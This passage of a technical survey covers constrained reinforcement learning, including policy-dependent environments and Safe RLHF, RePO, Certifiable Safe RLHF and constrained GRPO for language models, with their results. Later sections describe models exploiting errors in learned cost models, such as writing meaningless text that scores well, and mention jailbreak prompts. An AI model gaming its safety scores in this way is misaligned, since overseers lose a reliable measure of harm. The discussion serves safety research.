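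The mixture result assumes that the environment reacts to the policy drawn for each run. Pedestrians who form an opinion of a robot over several weeks would presumably react to the whole mixture instead. Mandal does not cover this case.

### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues reached a related conclusion from decision theory, two years before the performative framework. A Newcomblike decision process is a Markov decision process in which rewards and transitions may depend on the policy as well as on the action. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player not to take a second, open box.

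In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the player's policy but not the outcome of its random choices. If the policy takes only the closed box with probability q, taking that box alone earns 10q on average and taking both earns 5 + 10q, so taking both earns 5 more for any given q. But the policy's overall average is 5 + 5q, so the best policy always takes only the closed box and earns 10. Bell and colleagues compare taking both boxes to a driving style that lets others cut in without risk.

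A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that policy. Here the only ratifiable policy takes both boxes and earns 5. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Such a learner estimates the value of each action and increasingly picks the one with the highest estimate. If it settled on any other policy, it would eventually estimate the values accurately enough to find a better action, and it would move away from that policy. The proof requires the estimates to become accurate for every action, including those that the policy avoids. A learner that stops exploring can settle on any deterministic policy, even the optimal one.

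A policy that is ratifiable in every state is also performatively stable, because a policy that takes only the best available actions in every state is optimal when the environment is held fixed.

This matters for safety because most constrained learners turn the cost into a penalty. Suppose the first robot's reward is again 0.4 + 0.6p, and the learner subtracts λ times the cost. At the cost limit, where p = 0.434, expected cost rises by 0.72 per unit of p, so the multiplier that reflects the true trade-off is 0.6/0.72 = 0.83. With this multiplier, a value-based learner weighs only the measured cost of its next trip, so it favours going fast until the cost of a fast trip reaches 0.6/0.83 = 0.72. This happens at p = 0.87, where the expected cost is 0.63, over three times the limit. The multiplier must be 1.30 to make p = 0.434 ratifiable.

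Even with the right multiplier, a learner may not settle on a policy. With λ = 1.30, going fast is better when the robot always goes slow, and going slow is better when it always goes fast, so the only ratifiable policy is the mixture. Bell and colleagues show that a learner that picks the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional exploration, can't settle in such cases because it never mixes actions in the required proportions. They also construct a three-action problem in which learners fail to settle even if they do mix actions, with probabilities that rise smoothly with estimated value.

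One response is to evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) does this with an agent that maximizes the lowest expected reward consistent with its beliefs. The implementation covers only problems without a sequence of states.

### Staying within the limit during retraining

No published version of performative reinforcement learning appears to include a cost limit that reacts to the policy, so none appears to guarantee that the policies deployed during retraining stay within such a limit. The constrained methods for single decisions do not provide this guarantee either, because their guarantees cover only the final decision or the previous environment.

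For the robot, a simple precaution would be enough. Suppose the designer knows that the cost of a fast trip changes by at most ℓ per unit change in p. When moving from p to p′, the learner can require

p′ (c(p) + ℓ|p′ − p|) ≤ 0.2.

The bracket is at least as large as the cost after people react, so every policy that passes is safe, and a safe current policy always passes. With ℓ = 1, the first robot moves from 0.2 to 0.391, then to 0.426, and approaches 0.434 from below. With cost 0.05 + 1.6p² and ℓ = 3.2, the robot moves from 0.2 to 0.345, then to 0.419, and approaches 0.479. Plain retraining does not converge in this second case.

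In a full Markov decision process, the designer would also need a bound on how much the transition probabilities change in response to the policy, because they determine how often the policy reaches each state. Such bounds are hard to obtain. Mandal says the sensitivity assumptions behind the existing convergence theorems are hard to verify, and the theorems use these assumptions only to show that retraining converges.

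The precaution also depends on measuring the cost after people have finished adapting. Suppose the first robot has just moved from 0.2 to 0.391, and the learner measures the cost when people are only halfway through adapting. The learner finds 0.377 instead of 0.435 and moves to 0.454. Once people have fully adapted to that policy, the expected cost is 0.215, which is above the limit.

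## Safety constraints in training language models

A chatbot should give useful answers but not, for example, working instructions for a crime. Nobody can write down a cost function for harmful text, so developers train a neural network to estimate one from people's judgments of responses that earlier versions of the chatbot wrote. The estimated cost function therefore depends on earlier policies.

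### The constrained problem

A language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The scores arrive only when the response is complete, so we can also treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as a single action. With a reward r(x, y) for helpfulness and a cost c(x, y) for harm, the problem is to

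maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the averages cover both prompts and responses. The KL term, with weight β, penalises the policy for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training.

If the cost function c never changed, the safety constraint would be a fixed-cost constraint. The state already contains the full history of the response, so the designer doesn't need to add the remaining budget to it. Even "at most 1% of responses may be harmful" is a linear constraint, with a cost of 1 on the last token of each harmful response.

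In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a network learns scores that predict their choices. RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which people prefer response y to response y′ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is y's score minus that of y′. If z is 2, they prefer y 88% of the time. Ordinary RLHF learns a single overall score, while constrained RLHF learns the reward and the cost separately.

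### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) describe their method as the first to combine RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning. Their 70 annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violations. The cost model is trained on the harm rankings to score worse responses higher, and on the safety labels to score harmful responses above zero and safe ones below. Annotators agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give a single overall ranking.

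Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model that often gave harmful answers, and trained it in three rounds:

1. From the second round on, researchers attack the latest model to find prompts that still produce harmful answers.
2. The latest model writes three to six responses to each prompt, and annotators label them.
3. The researchers fit a reward model and a cost model.
4. They train the language model with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, using the model from the start of the round as the reference policy.

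The limit d was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. The multiplier update is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ (C(π) − d),

where C(π) is a moving average of the learned cost. This keeps λ positive but makes it slow to recover from a low value. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 above the limit, λ needs more than 100 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1. The ordinary additive update would need 12.

The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that human labelers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In pairwise comparisons by people, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

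Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive multiplier. In theory a fixed weight should be enough, because a KL penalty leaves exactly one best policy for each weight, whereas every policy of the one-decision robot was equally good at the critical multiplier. The adaptive multiplier's advantage is therefore that it finds a suitable weight during training, and a finer search over fixed weights might have matched it.

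### A cost model fitted to earlier policies

The cost model is trained on labelled responses from the policy at the start of a round, but the policy then changes during the round. Suppose the cost model assigns −5 to a kind of harmful response that should get 5, and 1% of the old policy's responses are of this kind. This lowers the estimated average cost by only 0.1. If training raises the share of these responses to 30%, the estimate is 3 too low, and a policy that seems to be well within the limit may be outside it.

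A KL penalty only weakly discourages such a shift. Raising the share of these responses from 1% to 30% requires a KL divergence of about 0.78. With a KL weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by only 0.08, so the shift still raises the objective overall if these responses receive even 1 point more reward than the ones they replace.

A strict KL limit of 0.01 would keep the share of misjudged responses from growing beyond 2.7%, from a starting point of 1%, but it would also stop the model from becoming safe. Cutting harmful responses from 53% to 2.45% in one step requires a KL divergence of at least 0.64, and a limit that loose would let the share of misjudged responses grow to 26%.

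A KL term and fresh labelling work better together because the KL term slows the growth of misjudged responses within a round, and labellers can identify those that have become common in the next. Among 1,000 labelled responses, a kind of response that makes up 1% of the output appears about 10 times, and one that makes up 26% appears about 260 times. Resetting the reference policy each round keeps that policy close to the responses people have just labelled. The process resembles retraining in an environment that reacts to the policy, except that the harm of a given response stays the same and only the estimate of that harm changes.

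In later rounds, however, researchers wrote new attacks against the latest model, so the distribution of prompts, which are the starting states, also depended on the policy.

The cost model labelled 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The later responses may have been harder to classify. These figures don't measure drift directly, because that would require testing each cost model on responses from the policy trained against it.

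Later work often does not collect fresh labels. Liu and colleagues, whose method trains against the worst objective in a set, tested it on a language model with a limit on average cost, using the cost model that the Safe RLHF team had published. Others have used the team's published models, which were fitted without any responses from the language models being trained.

### Average limits and individual prompts

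Dai and colleagues first wrote their constraint as c(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. They replaced it with a limit on the average of c(x, y) because the stricter version is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that many other works relax the constraint in the same way.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation". If one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the policy satisfies the constraint, although the second response is harmful. The policy can also offset harmful responses by making already safe refusals even more cautious.

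A limit on average harm applies the same penalty weight, λ, to every prompt. With λ = 0.5, training favors a harmful answer whose harm score is 10 higher than a refusal's whenever its reward is more than 5 higher. Harmful answers therefore tend to be concentrated on the prompts where they are most useful to the person asking.

Peng and colleagues showed that a limit on average cost can still allow many unsafe responses. Their model's average cost was already below the limit, but it responded unsafely to nearly half the prompts. Training with the average limit left it prone to unsafe responses, while their own method, RePO, reduced the number.

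RePO replaces the cost c with max(0, c), so safe responses no longer offset harmful ones in the average cost. The new average is zero only if every response is safe. For a given cost model, this is still a fixed-cost constraint, with a limit of zero. No policy can have an average below zero, so RePO's multiplier can only rise, and the researchers cap it. Each training update uses the reward from every response but penalizes only the unsafe ones.

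The method can't make harmful responses impossible when the model samples freely, because a language model normally gives every token some probability.

Peng and colleagues trained both Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B with the published Safe RLHF reward and cost models. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns one aim at a time, directly from preference labels. The last two columns give the percentage of responses judged safe.

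| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0 | 23.7 |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6 | 51.2 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1 | 72.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6 | 22.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7 | 45.9 |
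| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7 | 25.0 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5 | 68.6 |

RePO was the safest method for both models by both measures, and it didn't reduce the reward. The two columns are not directly comparable because the GPT-4 evaluation used a largely different set of prompts. GPT-4 still classified more than a quarter of RePO's responses as unsafe, so RePO is far from ensuring safety on every prompt.

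*Every Sample Counts* (2026) applies the same idea to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example responses. Each example has its own constraint and a slack variable that lets the model exceed the constraint in return for a penalty. If the penalty is proportional to the slack, it is equivalent to RePO's, because the smallest slack that permits a cost c is max(0, c).

Other researchers keep a requirement on the whole distribution of prompts but make it stricter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet its limit, and aims to guarantee that the model meets it with a chosen level of confidence. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs instead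 of the average.

### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, change both the cost model and how training enforces the limit. They argue that rankings distort the cost because, when annotators compare two safe responses, the cost model has to score one as more harmful. Enough such comparisons could push that response's score above zero despite its safe label. By their calculation, five responses are enough.

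That calculation holds the safer response's cost fixed at −0.9. If the model can lower this cost too, it can satisfy the comparisons while keeping both responses' costs below zero. Dai and colleagues penalised large scores in their later rounds, which limits how far the model can do this, but the problem is still less certain to occur than the calculation suggests.

The new cost model is Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on 2,500 prompt-response pairs that people labelled safe or unsafe but did not rank. It outputs a number between 0 and 1. The training set includes harmless responses with alarming words, because Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to keywords. For example, it marked a response advising someone to call a locksmith as unsafe.

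Both cost models scored responses to 1,000 prompts, and people checked the responses that each model accepted. Of the responses written by Safe RLHF, the new cost model accepted 786, and people judged 714 of those safe. The old one accepted only 94, of which 86 were safe. About 91% of the responses each model accepted were safe, but the old model rejected at least 88% of the safe responses.

This result is hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' tests, in which a published Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.6% of Safe RLHF's responses. Different prompts may explain part of the gap between 9% and 91%, but probably not all of it.

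For training, Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty on any excess:

maximise R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d).

As with Sun and colleagues' penalty on excess predicted cost, λ only has to be large enough. For the one-decision robot, any λ above 0.6 makes p = 0.3 the best policy.

Pandit and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and R_max, a penalty λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the violation to at most ε and loses no reward relative to the constrained optimum. If R_max is 10 and ε is 0.05, this guarantee requires a λ of at least 200. In practice, they used a moderate value. At λ = 30, every response in their test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful.

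The method of Pandit and colleagues uses a rectified penalty, as RePO does, but applies it to the average cost of the responses rather than to each one, so it does not prevent safety compensation. If two responses cost 0.05 and 0.9 and the limit is 0.5, the average of 0.475 incurs no penalty, whereas a penalty on each response would count an excess of 0.4 for the second. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average, and say that a limit on every response would make training brittle.

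People compared the trained model with three others on 1,172 prompts. The figures count each tie as half a win.

| Compared with | Helpfulness wins | Harmlessness wins |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 54% | 59% |
| SACPO | 60% | 52% |
| P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO | 57% | 51% |

On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, the new method gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. But these counts come from the same new cost model that was used to train the new method. Pandit and colleagues also changed the cost model and the penalty together, and leave measuring the effect of each to future work.

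### Limits in group-relative training

PPO needs a second network to estimate how good each state is. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now a common way to train language models, samples several responses to the same prompt instead. It scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the group's average.

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, add limits and multipliers to GRPO. Each cost is 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so each limit is a permitted rate of violations. The main difficulty is when to standardise. If the learner combines the reward and costs before standardising, the multipliers alone no longer determine how much each part counts. For example, if the reward has a standard deviation of 10 within the group and a cost has one of 0.3, equal multipliers give the reward about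 33 times as much influence as the cost. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each part before combining them.

Standardising costs within each group of responses also makes the effective penalty for a violation depend on how often the current policy commits it. If one response in a group of eight breaks a rule, the standardised cost of breaking it is 3.0 higher than that of obeying it. If four do, the difference is 2.0. If all eight do, every standardised cost is zero, and the constraint gives no signal for that prompt, even though the model most needs one there. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian.

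The experiments covered a grid world, simulated driving and school mathematics, but not harmful text. The driving experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to avoid collisions, stay on the road and drive in the right direction in 99% of scenes. The table gives the results on real scenes. The overall score, between 0 and 1, also counts progress and comfort.

| Method | No collision at fault | On the road | Right direction | Overall score |
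|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 |
| GRPO on the overall score | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.612 |
| PPO with multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 |
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardise first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 |

Standardising first gave the highest overall score, but the car still left the road in 7.2% of scenes, above the permitted 1%. On synthetic scenes that required the car to recover from mistakes, PPO with multipliers scored slightly higher (0.536 compared with 0.516).

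In the mathematics test, the reward favoured short solutions, and the constraints required correct, properly formatted answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with constrained GRPO answered 88.7% of problems correctly. Training with GDPO, which doesn't use Lagrange multipliers, gave 76.8% accuracy with solutions half as long, and PPO with multipliers gave 89.1% with longer ones. A program can check whether an answer is correct, so these experiments don't show how well constrained GRPO would work with a cost model that makes mistakes.

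### Exploiting a learned cost

A learner can exploit errors in a learned cost just as it can exploit errors in a learned reward. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only shift the difficulty of specification, and their objection is especially strong here because the constraint is itself a neural network's estimate.

One advantage of a limit over a reward is that the learner has no incentive to lower the cost further once it meets the limit, whereas it keeps maximising a reward without end. Dai and colleagues observed this in their third round of training, which mostly maintained the level of harmlessness the model had already reached.

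When someone asks how to commit a crime, the most helpful answer is often the most harmful one. Even among the responses that the cost model accepts, the reward therefore favours harmful ones that the cost model failed to detect.

The same problem arises without any training. Pandit and colleagues also consider generating several candidate responses and choosing the one with the highest reward after the penalty. They show that, when the reward and cost models contain errors, adding candidates can make the choice worse. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of being a harmful response that gets a low score from the cost model and a higher reward than any safe candidate. The chance of choosing such a response is about 10% with 10 candidates and 63% with 100. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* balances reward against cost as the model responds, without changing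 the model's weights, but still relies on the learned scores.

Peng and colleagues had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully during training to keep the model from writing meaningless text that scored well on both, which is a sign of exploitation. Their results for Alpaca-7B also fit the objection. Safe RLHF, which trains against a learned cost, scored as safer than SACPO under the cost model but less safe under GPT-4. This evidence is weak because the two evaluations used different prompts and the order did not reverse for Llama3.2-3B.

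Training against a learned cost can still reduce real harm, at least on prompts similar to those in training. The best evidence comes from judges that played no part in the training. A fall in the learned cost alone, such as the one that *BeaverTails* (2023) reports for an early Safe RLHF run, could mean either less harm or better evasion of the cost model. People found far fewer harmful responses after Safe RLHF, and GPT-4 rated both of RePO's models as much safer after training.

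Safety is harder to maintain on unfamiliar prompts. Dai and colleagues measured the 2.45% rate of harmful responses on their own evaluation set, but in Peng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 judged nearly half of a Safe RLHF model's responses unsafe. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their model may also become unsafe as people invent new jailbreaks. A high-confidence guarantee would not solve this problem if it covered only the learned cost on a fixed distribution of prompts.
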